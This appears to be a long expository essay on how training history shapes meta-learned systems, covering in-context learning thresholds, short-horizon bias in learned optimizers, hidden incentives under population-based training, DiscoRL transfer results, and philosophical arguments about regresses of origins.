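A network trained on only a few tasks can memorize them all, and if it does, it has nothing left to learn during the run. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) studied when this stops in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels with a random linear map and shuffling the labels. A transformer read a series of labeled images from one task and had to classify the next image. It showed three kinds of behavior as the number of training tasks grew.

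| Training tasks | On a task from training | On a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Few | accurate at once, with no further improvement | fails |
| More | improves as it reads examples and identifies the task | fails |
| Many | improves as it reads examples | improves as it reads examples |

The third kind required at least 8,192 (2¹³) tasks and a large enough network. Transformers that reached it could also learn from quite different images. After meta-training on digits and reading 99 labeled pictures of clothing, they classified the next picture correctly 62% of the time. With the same examples, gradient descent reached 51% and MAML 48%. Kirsch and colleagues suggest that MAML did poorly because reusing features helps less when tasks vary so widely, which fits the limits of Raghu's result.

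They also found that performance depended more on the size of the network's working memory, where it keeps what it has learned so far, than on its number of weights, as one would expect if learning happens during the run. But whether a learner emerged did not depend only on the number of tasks. With many tasks and small batches, some networks had neither memorized nor learned to learn after 50,000 training steps. Using one fixed order of labels for part of each batch removed the delay.

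Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, made the contrast exact. In their tasks, y equals w times x plus noise, where w is a list of eight numbers that defines the task. A transformer reads up to 16 pairs of x and y and predicts the next y. Its training used a fixed set of M tasks. Two predictors then compete to describe what it does. With a single number for w and noise of variance σ², the first is

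ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σ(y − wᵢx)² / 2σ²)

This predictor assumes that the current task is one of the M training tasks and averages over them according to how well each fits. The second is ridge regression, which allows for any w:

ŵ = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose the only training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and σ² is 0.25, as in the experiments. The network is given four examples from a new task, each with x = 1 and y = 3. Ridge regression estimates w at 2.82. The first predictor estimates 1.00, the nearest training task, and more examples like these will not change its estimate. If the examples come from the training task w = 1 instead, the first predictor estimates 1.00 and ridge regression 0.94. Memorizing the training tasks therefore gives more accurate estimates than ridge regression on those tasks, but less accurate ones on new tasks.

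With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor, and as M increased it moved toward ridge regression. Training on more data from the same tasks made the network memorize more when M was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768), but brought it closer to ridge regression when M was above it. For a smaller transformer, the threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹². The threshold rose with the number of dimensions and fell with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

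This is awkward for the simple origin view. The first predictor has the lowest possible training loss, whatever M is. Yet above the threshold, the transformers learned a procedure with a higher training loss that worked better on new tasks. Anyone who assumed, as in rational analysis, that training had achieved its objective would have predicted the wrong behavior. Raventós and colleagues suspect that the training process favors the more general solution. If so, the explanation still lies in the network's origin, but it depends as much on how training searches for solutions as on what it rewards.

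*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorizing to generalizing in several settings, including one about drawing balls from urns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) shows that the variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. The training tasks came from one region of a sphere, and the test tasks came from the opposite side. The transformers generalized only when the training region extended at least about 120 degrees from its center, where 180 degrees would cover the whole sphere. A network trained on a great many tasks can therefore still fail on unfamiliar ones if the training tasks are too much alike.

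The answer can also change during training. Below the threshold, the transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues at first came closer to ridge regression and later memorized. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies such temporary generalization and proposes that above some critical number of tasks, the network never starts memorizing. So two copies of a network saved at different points in the same training run may differ in whether they learn from their input or recall a stored task.

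None of these thresholds carries over directly to large language models, because nobody knows how to divide a huge body of text into tasks and count them. A circuit called the induction head supports in-context learning in these models, but knowing that a model can learn from its input doesn't settle whether it did so in a particular case. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognizes tasks it learned in training. Small transformers do either, depending on how they were trained, but for large models the question has to be asked again for each behavior.

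### Swapping the buttons

An experiment with two networks of the same design would settle the disputed reading of the two-step task. The first network would train as in Wang and colleagues' 2016 study, with button 1 leading mostly to room X in every episode. The second would train for the same number of episodes, but chance would decide at the start of each episode which button leads mostly to which room. Both networks would then be frozen and tested on episodes where button 1 leads mostly to room Y.

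Suppose room X gives the reward in such an episode. A network with the old map in its weights will keep pressing button 1 and get a reward on 30% of trials, while a network that works out the map as it plays will switch to button 2 and approach 70%. If the results match these predictions, the first network got its map from meta-training and the second got it during the run, and the choice of training episodes caused the difference. If the first network also approaches 70%, it was not following a stored rule.

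A language model could take the same test without any retraining. The experimenters would invent new names for the buttons and rooms and draw the transitions at random for each conversation. If the model's choices followed those transitions, it must have used information from the conversation. To find out whether it learned how to use that information from published accounts of the task, the experimenters would also need a second model, trained on the same text minus those accounts.

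## Does training history add anything once the mechanism is known?

The swapped-button test uses a network's behavior to find out about its training. More often, people know how developers trained a system and want to predict what it will do on an input nobody has tried.

Anyone who knew the system's full state would not need the training record to predict its behavior, because the history adds no information once the state and the input are known. The full state is easy to know for the optimizer with one step size. The developers of a large network also have its full state, because they store every weight, but they can't run the network on every input or tell from the weights what it would do on the inputs they haven't tried. So a training record may be useful only because people understand so little of the mechanism, or it may contain something that even a perfect inspection of the mechanism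 would miss.

### Short runs and small steps

Each change to φ takes at least one run, so researchers usually meta-train optimizers on much shorter runs than people will use them for. Wu, Ren and colleagues showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) that short runs favor step sizes that are too small for long runs. This bias arises only when the gradients are noisy and the loss is steeper in some directions than in others.

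The noise arises because networks train on random batches of data. Wu and colleagues model it by letting the minimum jump around. At each step the optimizer receives the gradient h(θ − c), where c is a random number with mean zero and variance σ². Without momentum, the update is

θ ← (1 − φh)θ + φhc

and the average of θ² follows

E[θ²] ← (1 − φh)² E[θ²] + (φh)²σ²

The first term shrinks the old distance from the minimum if φh is below 2. The second adds new noise that grows with φ.

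Now let one φ serve two directions, a steep one with h = 4 and a shallow one with h = 0.04, with σ² = 1 in both. Suppose training has already brought the steep weight to zero, while the shallow weight is still at 10. The loss, ½hE[θ²] summed over both directions, starts at 2, all of it from the shallow direction. If meta-training scores φ after a single step, the best value is

φ = Σh²E[θ²] / Σh³(E[θ²] + σ²) = 0.16 / 64.01 ≈ 0.0025

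One step can barely reduce the loss in the shallow direction but can easily add noise in the steep direction, so the best step is very small. Over 100 steps, the steep direction's loss levels off at 4φ/(1 − 2φ), while the shallow direction's falls to about 2(1 − 0.04φ)²⁰⁰. Their sum is lowest at φ ≈ 0.11, which is 44 times the best value for one step.

| Step size | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 100 steps |
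|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| 0.11 | 2.37 | 1.39 |
| 0.25 for 80 steps, then 1/8, 1/12, 1/16 and so on | 3.96 | 0.48 |

The schedule in the last row does best by far because it first covers most of the distance in the shallow direction and then removes the noise. But after 80 steps its loss is 2.40, higher than at the start, so anyone who scored it then would reject it.

Wu and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. A schedule fitted to the whole run ended with a loss of 4.25, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed step size and momentum. Choosing the best values for each next step ended with a loss of 63.86, worse than keeping them fixed. They also fitted schedules for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than 1,000 times as high with the schedule chosen on 100-step runs as with the one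 chosen on 20,000-step runs.

If the settings can change at every step, choosing the best next step is also best in the long run when there is no noise, or when steepness and noise are both equal in every direction. The original worked example has no noise, but the best φ still depended somewhat on the unroll length because one fixed value had to serve the whole run.

Cutting a long run into segments can cause the same bias if meta-training ignores how each segment affects later ones. In the two-direction example at φ = 0.05, the loss after 100 steps has a slope of −5.8 with respect to φ, so φ should go up. But if meta-training scores each step separately and treats the weights at the start of that step as fixed, all 100 slopes are positive, about 1.7 on average, and φ goes down.

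Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this reversal in a real network in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2019). They meta-trained the learning rate of Adam on a small digit classifier, starting close to the best value. Short segments lowered the learning rate and worsened performance, while longer segments raised the rate and improved performance. Summed over a whole run, the gradients from short segments tended to point away from the true gradient.

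Persistent evolution strategies correct for cutting a run into segments, but they give no information about late stages of training that the runs never reach. In July 2026 Huang and colleagues still described the meta-training of learned optimizers as biased toward short runs. Researchers commonly draw the length of each run at random so that, for example, a length between 100 and 200 steps is as likely as one between 200 and 400. If lengths ranged from 100 to 10,000 steps, half the runs would stop before step 1,000, and every run would repeat the early steps. Huang and colleagues therefore resume some runs from saved points.

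Someone who knew only how long the meta-training runs were could therefore have predicted trouble on long runs. But the prediction has exceptions, such as Celo2, which worked on runs 25 times longer than any in its meta-training. A likely reason is that its users set the step size themselves, so meta-training could not make it too small. We can tell when the length of the meta-training runs predicts trouble only if we know which parts of the mechanism meta-training controlled.

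In the two-direction example, someone who fully understood the mechanism would not need the history, because the step size of 0.0025 and the two steepnesses already imply that a long run will go slowly. For a real learned optimizer, someone who didn't know the history would have to test it on long runs, which takes a lot of compute. Knowing the history gives a reason to suspect problems on long runs without that testing.

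### The same inner learner, with and without an outer loop

The code of a learning rule can also mislead readers about what its learners will do. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
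|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues used a learning rule that counts only the current reward, so their agents should learn to defect.

Defection is the desired behavior in this test. The game represents systems that are supposed to do well on the inputs they get without changing future inputs to make the job easier. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning about its readers or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

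Without an outer loop, the agents almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added one, population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth at regular intervals. It also randomly changes the learning rates. The rewards and the inner learning rule stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate. When copying happens, a habitual cooperator is getting a reward of 0 and a habitual defector −0.5, so the outer loop tends to copy cooperators even while the inner rule pushes each agent toward defecting.

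Two control experiments separated possible causes of cooperation. Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over an interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, which suggests that looking further ahead was one cause. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals. A second cause may be that an agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so it receives rewards from the better row of the table.

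The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action, again counting only the current round. In 10 of 30 runs the agent mostly cooperated, because it tended to repeat its previous action and so mainly compared the reward for cooperating after cooperation (0) with the reward for defecting after defection (−0.5). This happened only with a particular initial memory and starting state. Still, it shows that an agent can cooperate without an outer loop.

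To remove the effect, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the agents through parallel copies of the game so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation goes to the next agent in that copy. Cooperation fell nearly to its level without an outer loop, although it still reached as much as 20% with ten agents and one-step intervals. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved the predictions faster but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers more, and swapping did not noticeably reduce those changes. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the copies had diverged and so required different behavior.

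These results show that training history matters when only the inner learning rule is known, but not that it matters once the agent itself is known, since each agent in the main experiment is a single number that determines its probability of defecting. Predicting an agent's behavior a thousand rounds later is harder, because the inner rule would presumably turn a cooperator back into a defector if the outer loop's copying stopped. That prediction requires knowing whether the outer loop is still running, which is a fact about the present rather than about training history.

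### Predicting a network without its weights

Small transformers allow a more exact test of how far a training record can go. As Raventós and colleagues found, such networks may memorize their training tasks or learn a general method, depending on the number of tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* predicts the mixture from the training conditions. With M for the output of a predictor that knows only the training tasks, and G for the output of one that allows for any task, the network's output should be

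pM + (1 − p)G, with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η)) and η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks. C is the penalty for its greater complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the lower loss, so p is small and the network generalizes. As N grows, the lower loss counts for more and the network shifts toward memorizing.

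The two predictors have equal weight when η is zero, which happens at

N = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the ratio of C to ΔL would quadruple the time before memorizing takes over. More training tasks make memorizing more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, so the time should rise faster than the number of tasks, and in the experiments it did. The formula also implies that a network trained on a great many tasks will still drift slowly toward memorizing. Raventós and colleagues had reported that further training only brings such a network closer to the general method, but the drift appeared in the balls-and-urns setting.

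The predictions were very accurate, including for combinations of number of tasks and training length that the researchers had not used for fitting. On average, R² was 0.97 for regression, agreement was 0.92 for classification, and rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns.

This is strong evidence that a few facts about training can replace a great many weights in predicting a network's behavior. It is weaker evidence that knowing the training history makes it unnecessary to examine the network, because the researchers had to fit α, β (an exponent inside C) and γ to the outputs of some networks before they could predict the others. Wider networks memorized more, which the formula accommodates with a smaller β, so its predictions also depend on the network's design. The researchers tested the formula only on sequences from the training tasks, and how a network will behave on a new task is usually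 harder to know and more important.

A formula like this also needs the right list of candidate strategies. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a task that a transformer could solve either from its weights or from its context. In-context learning appeared and later faded, and a combination of the two strategies that the researchers had not expected replaced it. They could have missed this combination if they had assumed that the network must use one strategy, the other, or a weighted average of their outputs.

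### DiscoRL in unfamiliar conditions

If training conditions explain a learning rule's behavior, they should also explain where the rule fails outside those conditions. Two studies from November 2026 tested DiscoRL-type rules outside their training conditions.

Gaspard meta-trained a new rule, GREMLIN, on 16 games made of random neural networks. Each game has four actions, gives a reward at every step and ends after 128 steps. Gaspard then froze the rule and used it to train new agents on those 16 games, on four similar ones, and on six that people had designed. Agents did better with GREMLIN than with the same rule before meta-training on all 26 games, but worse than DQN on most of them, including all six human-designed games.

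The failures partly fit the training conditions. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing a two-part pendulum up to a target height, and it must build momentum before its actions bring any benefit. GREMLIN's agents almost never succeeded within 500,000 steps. Four of five did by 4 million steps, but their average score was then −227, against −82 for DQN. Since its training games gave rewards at every step, GREMLIN may have had little chance to learn how to train agents for delayed rewards. But Gaspard did only one meta-training run and did not vary the games, so other causes are just as possible. GREMLIN also had only about 225 million steps of meta-training, less than 1% of what Disco57 had.

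The results for Disco103, which Gaspard tested alongside GREMLIN, make the simple account look worse. Four of the six human-designed games were Atari games from Disco103's own meta-training. It beat DQN on two of them, Qbert and Seaquest, and lost on the other two. On Breakout, its agents scored 1.55, hardly more than the 1.42 that agents got from GREMLIN's untrained starting point, while DQN's scored 9.18. Gaspard's agents were small networks that took the console's memory as input, whereas Disco103 had been meta-trained to train larger networks that took the screen image as input. Whether Disco103 had trained on a game was therefore a poor guide to its success on that game. A full description of the training conditions might be a better guide, but it would have to specify which differences matter, and the training record alone doesn't show that.

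The other study, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, paired Disco103 with a partner that was also learning. Every environment in Disco103's meta-training had a single learner, so one would expect it to have trouble with an adapting partner. The study compared it with MAPPO, a hand-written algorithm for teams.

The opposite happened in a simulated flock, where one agent can shield the other from the wind. When the Disco103 agent's partner learned from flying with it, the team's average return over training was about 0.30 at every shielding strength. When the partner learned separately, in its own copy of the world, the return fell from −0.17 without shielding to −0.49 with the strongest shielding. MAPPO scored between 0.45 and 0.56 in every condition. The Disco103 rule, which had no earlier exposure to partners, thus depended much more than MAPPO on having a partner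 that adapted to it.

In a navigation task, Disco103 was far behind MAPPO after 131,000 steps but slightly ahead in return after a million, although its teams reached their goals together in 68% of episodes, compared with 95% for MAPPO's. In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with the partners they had trained with, while Disco103's scored only 2.8. With unfamiliar partners, Disco103's agents scored 10.0 and MAPPO's 3.0. That advantage is less impressive because Disco103's agents had scored about 13 with the same unfamiliar partners before any training. Both algorithms made their agents worse at working with unfamiliar partners, and the decline was larger with MAPPO.

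The researchers trace some of this to what they call partner-gradient blindness. When an agent changes, its partner learns something different, and this affects the agent in turn. Disco103 has no term for this indirect effect because nothing in its meta-training rewarded one. This account of the origin is plausible, but the missing term can't explain why Disco103 and MAPPO behave so differently, since MAPPO lacks it too.

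In the most direct test of the origin explanation, they continued the meta-training of Disco103 with one kind of partner or the other, then used each resulting rule to train new agents with each kind. If a rule's performance depends on similarity to its training conditions, it should do best with the kind of partner it had in meta-training. The estimated benefit of using the same kind of partner was −0.01 in navigation and 0.53 in Overcooked, both well within the range of chance.

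This result is weak evidence against the origin view, because the extra meta-training was tiny compared with the original. A later analysis found that one mismatched combination helped agents work with partners that followed fixed scripts, the opposite of what matching would predict. The researchers picked out that result after collecting the data, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

### History inside the present state

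*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) comes closer to holding the mechanism fixed while changing the history. The rule Disco103 has a memory that builds up while an agent learns. Luo trained some agents for a while, then gave the memory from their training to new, untrained agents. The rule's weights stayed the same throughout, as did the game, Catch, in which the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball.

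The donors had trained with rewards either a thousand times smaller or a thousand times larger than normal. The new agents all had the small rewards. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, they scored as follows.

| Donor's rewards | Memory free to change | Memory reset to the donor's after every update |
|---|---|---|
| Small, like the new agent's | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Large | 0.53 | 0.02 |

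An inherited memory formed under the wrong conditions did a lot of harm, especially when the rule could not revise it. When the new agents had large rewards instead, resetting the memory added no detectable harm.

So two learners with the same φ and the same task can end up very different because of what happened before either began. The memory is part of the full state, as with the optimizer that stored past gradients, so someone who could read it would not need to know where it came from. But it is much easier to predict the problem from the size of the donor's rewards.

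Training history can also persist in stored data. When Luo reversed the controls in Catch partway through training, Disco103 seemed to recover better than DQN, but the two could store different amounts of past experience. Once Luo matched the capacities, DQN did slightly better, and its lead grew when Luo also cleared the stored experience at the switch. At least part of Disco103's apparent advantage therefore came from a difference in how long old data was kept, rather than from a more adaptable learning rule.

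### Matched mechanisms, different histories

The useful comparison is between systems that an inspector can't tell apart but that may not be identical. Comparing exact copies can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them to behave alike.

A variation on the worked example shows what training history could add. Optimizer A multiplies every gradient by 0.318. Optimizer B does the same but first caps the gradient at 4, because its meta-training included a steeper task. Starting from θ = 1, the two take identical steps on inputs of 1 and 2. On an input of 3, the first gradient is 9, so A moves to −1.86 and B to −0.27. An inspector who had tried only the first two inputs would conclude that the mechanisms were the same, and the training records would give them a reason to try an input of 3. They wouldn't need the records if they could read both rules in full, because they would see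 the cap there.

Researchers could test this with many pairs of real networks, training the two networks in each pair on different data. They would continue until both networks gave the same answers on a large set of tests and the best tools for studying mechanisms found no difference between them. They would then ask three groups to predict what each network would do on new inputs. One group would get the weights and the tools, another the training record, and the third both. All three groups would commit to their predictions before the networks ran.

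If the group with both the weights and the training history did better than the group with only the weights, the history would have added something that inspection missed. Repeating the experiment as the tools improved would show whether this advantage shrinks. Screening off implies that the advantage would be zero for an inspector who understood everything, but it doesn't imply how close to zero people can get. If the advantage stayed large for networks that researchers believed they understood, the most likely explanation would be that they had not understood them.

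## Must the chain of origins end?

Anyone who explains a system by its training history can expect the question of where the training came from. Meta-training gave the optimizer in the worked example its φ of 0.318, but a person chose the two tasks and stopped the runs at two steps. That person's choices have a history too. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. The finished optimizer explains the overshoot.
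2. Meta-training explains the finished optimizer.
3. The people who set up meta-training explain why it had those tasks, that score and that unroll length.
4. Education, culture and evolution explain those people.
5. In general, every process that someone cites as an origin has an earlier origin of its own.
6. An explanation by origin is incomplete until it includes the origin of everything it cites.
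7. So no explanation by origin is ever complete.

The first four steps are only examples. The conclusion depends on the general claims that every origin has an earlier origin and that an explanation stays incomplete until the chain ends.

The claim that every origin has an earlier one is false of any actual machine. Learning and evolution take time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out that there is good evidence for a finite past. An infinite series of events could fit into a finite past only if the gaps between them shrank without limit. *Non-Wellfoundedness* (Rennick and Leuenberger, 2023) explains that a finite series in which nothing precedes itself must have a first member. Each step back leads to a new member, and eventually there are none left. If only adaptive processes count as origins, the series behind VeLO goes back no further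 than the beginning of life.

This does not affect the claim about completeness. The first member of a finite series has no origin within the series. If an explanation must include the origin of everything it cites, then every explanation that depends on that first member is incomplete, however long the series is.

The demand for completeness is too strict as a general rule. An open throttle explains why a car is going fast, even if the person giving that explanation can't explain where gasoline comes from. But the demand is reasonable when an explanation raises the same question about something else. For example, saying that another learner made a network does little to explain how the network can learn at all.

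Philosophers have faced the same problem about reasons for beliefs since antiquity. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace it to the Greek skeptic Agrippa, who held that a series of reasons must stop somewhere, go around in a circle or continue forever, and that none of these options is satisfactory. Each option has since found defenders, and each could also describe a learner's chain of origins.

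### An end of another kind

A series of learners could end in a process that produces learners without being one. The psychologist Donald Campbell thought evolution was such a process. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, his account begins with blind variation and selective retention. At the lowest level, trials occur without foresight about which will succeed, and only the good ones remain.

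What remains after selection can then do some of the selecting. Campbell called this a vicarious selector, because it tests new trials in place of the environment. For example, disgust at bitter food makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry instead of dying from it. Selectors form a nested hierarchy, since a selector can itself vary and be subject to selection. A loss in machine learning is also a vicarious selector, since it stands in for a slower test, such as whether people find the trained network useful.

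The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for a similar view in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975). The law of effect is the psychological principle that animals tend to repeat actions that have had good results. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Towers and Trees* (2025), Dennett's thesis is that any adaptive improvement must ultimately come from a process of generating and testing. The testing can happen inside a brain or a program, against criteria that an earlier process put there.

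Blind variation succeeds in the worked example. Suppose meta-training starts at φ = 0.1 and uses no gradients. Instead, it repeatedly changes φ by 0.05 in a random direction and keeps each change only if the summed loss falls. φ then climbs to 0.3 and stays there, because the loss is 0.123 at 0.3 but 0.158 at 0.25 and 0.140 at 0.35. The resulting optimizer overshoots by 20% on the steep task, although the direction of each change was random.

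A person still wrote the loss that determined which changes to keep, but natural selection needs no author. If organisms copy themselves with occasional errors, and some variants leave more copies than others, those variants become more common. This requires no purpose, so the series of purposes can end here, even though the series of causes continues back into chemistry.

That is enough if the question was about purpose or fit. Bickhard and Campbell's *Variations in Variation and Selection* describes variation and selection as the form of explanation best suited to "phenomena of fit", such as the match between an animal and its surroundings. Why there is any chemistry needs another kind of explanation, but that question is no longer about learners.

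Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, applies a similar idea to companies, bodies and AI. Many of these systems have a fast inner loss, which can be wrong, and a slow outer loss that trains and limits whatever optimizes the inner one. A company may use sales forecasts to make daily decisions, but it can also go bankrupt. Bankruptcy gives very little feedback, a single bit about what may be billions of decisions, but it is the real outcome that forecasts only stand in for. Gwern calls such outer losses the ground truth.

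A system's ground truth can still have an origin. Bankruptcy, for example, depends on laws that people wrote. Metz and colleagues overruled VeLO's meta-training loss when the optimizer did badly on long runs, so that loss was not even the ground truth. They applied a further standard, their own judgment, and their employer presumably had another. A standard that nobody set is several more steps back.

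Gwern's discussion of companies also suggests that eliminating failures alone does not produce much. Companies vary, and bad ones fail, but a successful company cannot copy itself accurately the way a bacterium can. Good management doesn't accumulate over generations of companies as a result, so somebody has to think of it again. The process at the end of the series has to copy what works as well as remove what doesn't, as natural selection does.

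Campbell and Dennett made the stronger claim that every adaptive improvement depends on blind trials somewhere. *Universal Selection Theory* warns that some versions of this claim may be true by definition. If "blind" just means going beyond what one already knows, every discovery is blind and no evidence could count against the theory. But it also quotes Campbell's bolder version, that blind variation and selective retention is fundamental to all genuine increases in knowledge.

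Gradient descent looks like a counterexample to the bolder version. The slope of the loss at φ = 0.1 shows that φ should go up, without trying a lower value first. Campbell could reply that this foresight comes from calculus, which people discovered through trials of their own. That may be true, but it would be very hard to show that every step came from blind trials. An answer to the regress needs only the weaker claim that blind selection can produce purposeful learners, and animals are good evidence for that.

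### A closed circle

The chain might instead form a circle, in which each member originates from another and none comes first. Causes ordinarily can't do this, because they come before their effects. For example, early dairy farming spread the genes for digesting milk, and those genes encouraged later dairy farming, so the events form a series in time rather than a circle.

In a more promising version, the character of the whole explains something about its members, rather than the members explaining each other one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such holistic explanations from circular ones, where A explains B and B explains A. The philosopher Laurence BonJour, for instance, held that a belief is justified because it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs.

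The worked example has a holistic explanation of this type. At φ = 0.318, the gentle task pulls φ up and the steep task pulls it down, each with a slope of 0.635. The pulls cancel, so φ stays there. If meta-training takes small enough steps, it reaches this value from any starting point, so the explanation can leave out where φ started and which values it passed through. The explanation relies on the tasks, the score and the unroll length together.

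Such an explanation can replace a long stretch of history, but it does not remove the need for an origin, because φ did not help choose the tasks. The causal loop would be complete only if φ influenced its own meta-training, as it can when an optimizer helps train itself.

Even a closed circle can leave something unexplained. If two optimizers keep copying each other's step size and both have a step size of 0.318, each has it because the other does. The same explanation would work if both had a step size of 1, so it explains why they agree but not why they agree on 0.318.

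The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about exchange rates. If a dollar is worth 0.70 pounds, then a pound is worth about 1.43 dollars, and each fact helps someone who knows only one of the currencies. But both currencies get their value from a complicated set of facts about economies and monetary policy. A circular explanation can show how things are related, but it is much less useful for showing where they came from.

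### A series without an end

Suppose every learner came from an earlier learner, without end. No actual series is like this, but the case is a good test of whether explanations by origin need the chain to end.

Leibniz thought that objects and their parts could not form a series like this. He argued in his letters to the theologian Antoine Arnauld that a composite thing gets its reality only from the things that compose it. If those were all composite too, and so on forever, none of them would have any reality. The contemporary philosopher Jonathan Schaffer agrees that in an endless series of dependence, being would be "infinitely deferred, never achieved".

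The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry with a bag of sugar. Anne borrows the bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. If the series ends, Anne's sugar came from the last person, who is now one bag short. If it never ends, Anne has gained a bag and nobody has lost one, because everyone else borrowed a bag and passed it on.

Ricki Bliss replies that this conflates two questions: why a particular thing has some property, which calls for a local explanation, and why anything has it at all, which calls for a global one. Anne has sugar because Breanna lent it to her, and Breanna got it from Craig. Everyone in the series has sugar for a local reason like this. The series doesn't explain why there is any sugar in it at all, but Bliss says it was never meant to.

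Graham Priest gives a similar example of an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active if the one before it is active, and in no other way. Either all of them are active or none are. If they are all active, the state of every object follows from the state of the one before. But nothing in the row explains why they are all active when they could all have been passive. Priest concedes that if this has an explanation, it must come from outside the row.

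The two sides disagree more about existence in general than about learners. We can answer a local question, such as "Why does this optimizer overshoot?", by tracing a few steps of the optimizer's history. An endless series of learners would not answer the global question, "Why are there any learners?", for the reason that Leibniz and Schaffer give. People often start with the local question and then treat the lack of a global answer as a defect in their explanation.

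There may also be a reason to prefer a series that ends, even if an endless one would explain every member too. Ross Cameron argues that a common foundation gives one explanation for everything that depends on it, while an endless series gives a separate explanation for each thing, and that unified explanations are generally better. Natural selection does unify many facts about animals that learn. But Francesco Orilia denies that a foundation provides more unity, and Cameron himself treats his argument only as a reason to think that no endless series actually exists, not as proof that one is impossible.

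### Passing a property along

The sugar example depends on the fact that people can only lend what they have. Many explanations have no such requirement. Following Bob Hale, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an explanation transmissive if it explains why one thing has a property by citing the fact that another thing has the same property. Whether a non-transmissive explanation succeeds doesn't depend on whether the other thing has the property.

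Medieval philosophers drew a similar distinction between causes. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give the example of a fire that heats a pot, which heats a stew. The pot can heat the stew only because the fire heated the pot, so without a source of heat the stew stays cold. They contrast this with the biblical line of Abraham, Isaac and Jacob. Isaac would not have existed without Abraham, but he fathered Jacob by sleeping with Rebecca, and the fact that Abraham was a father does not help explain how Isaac became one. Thomas Aquinas and others held that a series like the fire, pot and stew needs a first member, while a series of fathers and sons does not.

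The usual explanation of the overshoot is non-transmissive, because the process that produced the overshooting optimizer did not itself overshoot. Meta-training by gradient descent moves φ from 0.1 up to 0.318 in small steps and never exceeds 0.318, so no earlier overshoot needs explaining.

Explanations of other properties do trace them to something that already had them. If Huang and colleagues' optimizer picked up some habit by imitating Muon, one still has to ask how Muon got it. Likewise, if someone chose tasks because a teacher recommended them, one still has to ask why the teacher preferred them. Such a series has to reach a point where the habit or preference came from something that lacked it.

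This helps explain why Campbell and Dennett's answer is attractive. If only purposeful things could produce purposeful things, purpose would have to be passed along like Anne's sugar. Selection explains purposeful learners without relying on an earlier purpose, so it can end a transmissive series. The same series can contain both kinds of explanation, because it may pass along one property at every step but not another.

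### How distant origins fade

Some properties fall between these two cases, because a thing usually inherits them but sometimes gets them in another way. Atkinson and Peijnenburg use probability to work out how much the start of such a series matters. Their book is about reasons for beliefs, but they think the analysis could extend to causes if causes only make their effects more probable. One of their examples is a bacterium that may have inherited a trait from its mother.

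Let α be the probability that a bacterium has the trait if its mother has it, and β the probability if its mother lacks it. Let q be the claim that a particular bacterium has the trait, A₁ the claim that its mother does, A₂ the same for its grandmother, and so on. There are two ways for q to be true, so

P(q) = αP(A₁) + β(1 − P(A₁)) = β + (α − β)P(A₁)

The mother's probability depends on the grandmother's in the same way. Putting this in gives

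P(q) = β + β(α − β) + (α − β)²P(A₂)

After n links, the result is

P(q) = β[1 + (α − β) + … + (α − β)ⁿ⁻¹] + (α − β)ⁿP(Aₙ)

The distant ancestor appears only in the last term, so its influence on q is (α − β)ⁿ. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, each link multiplies the influence by 0.7.

| Links | P(q) if the ancestor lacks the trait | P(q) if the ancestor has it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.700 |
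| 2 | 0.340 | 0.830 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.723 | 0.168 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.676 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.666 | 0.667 | 0.001 |

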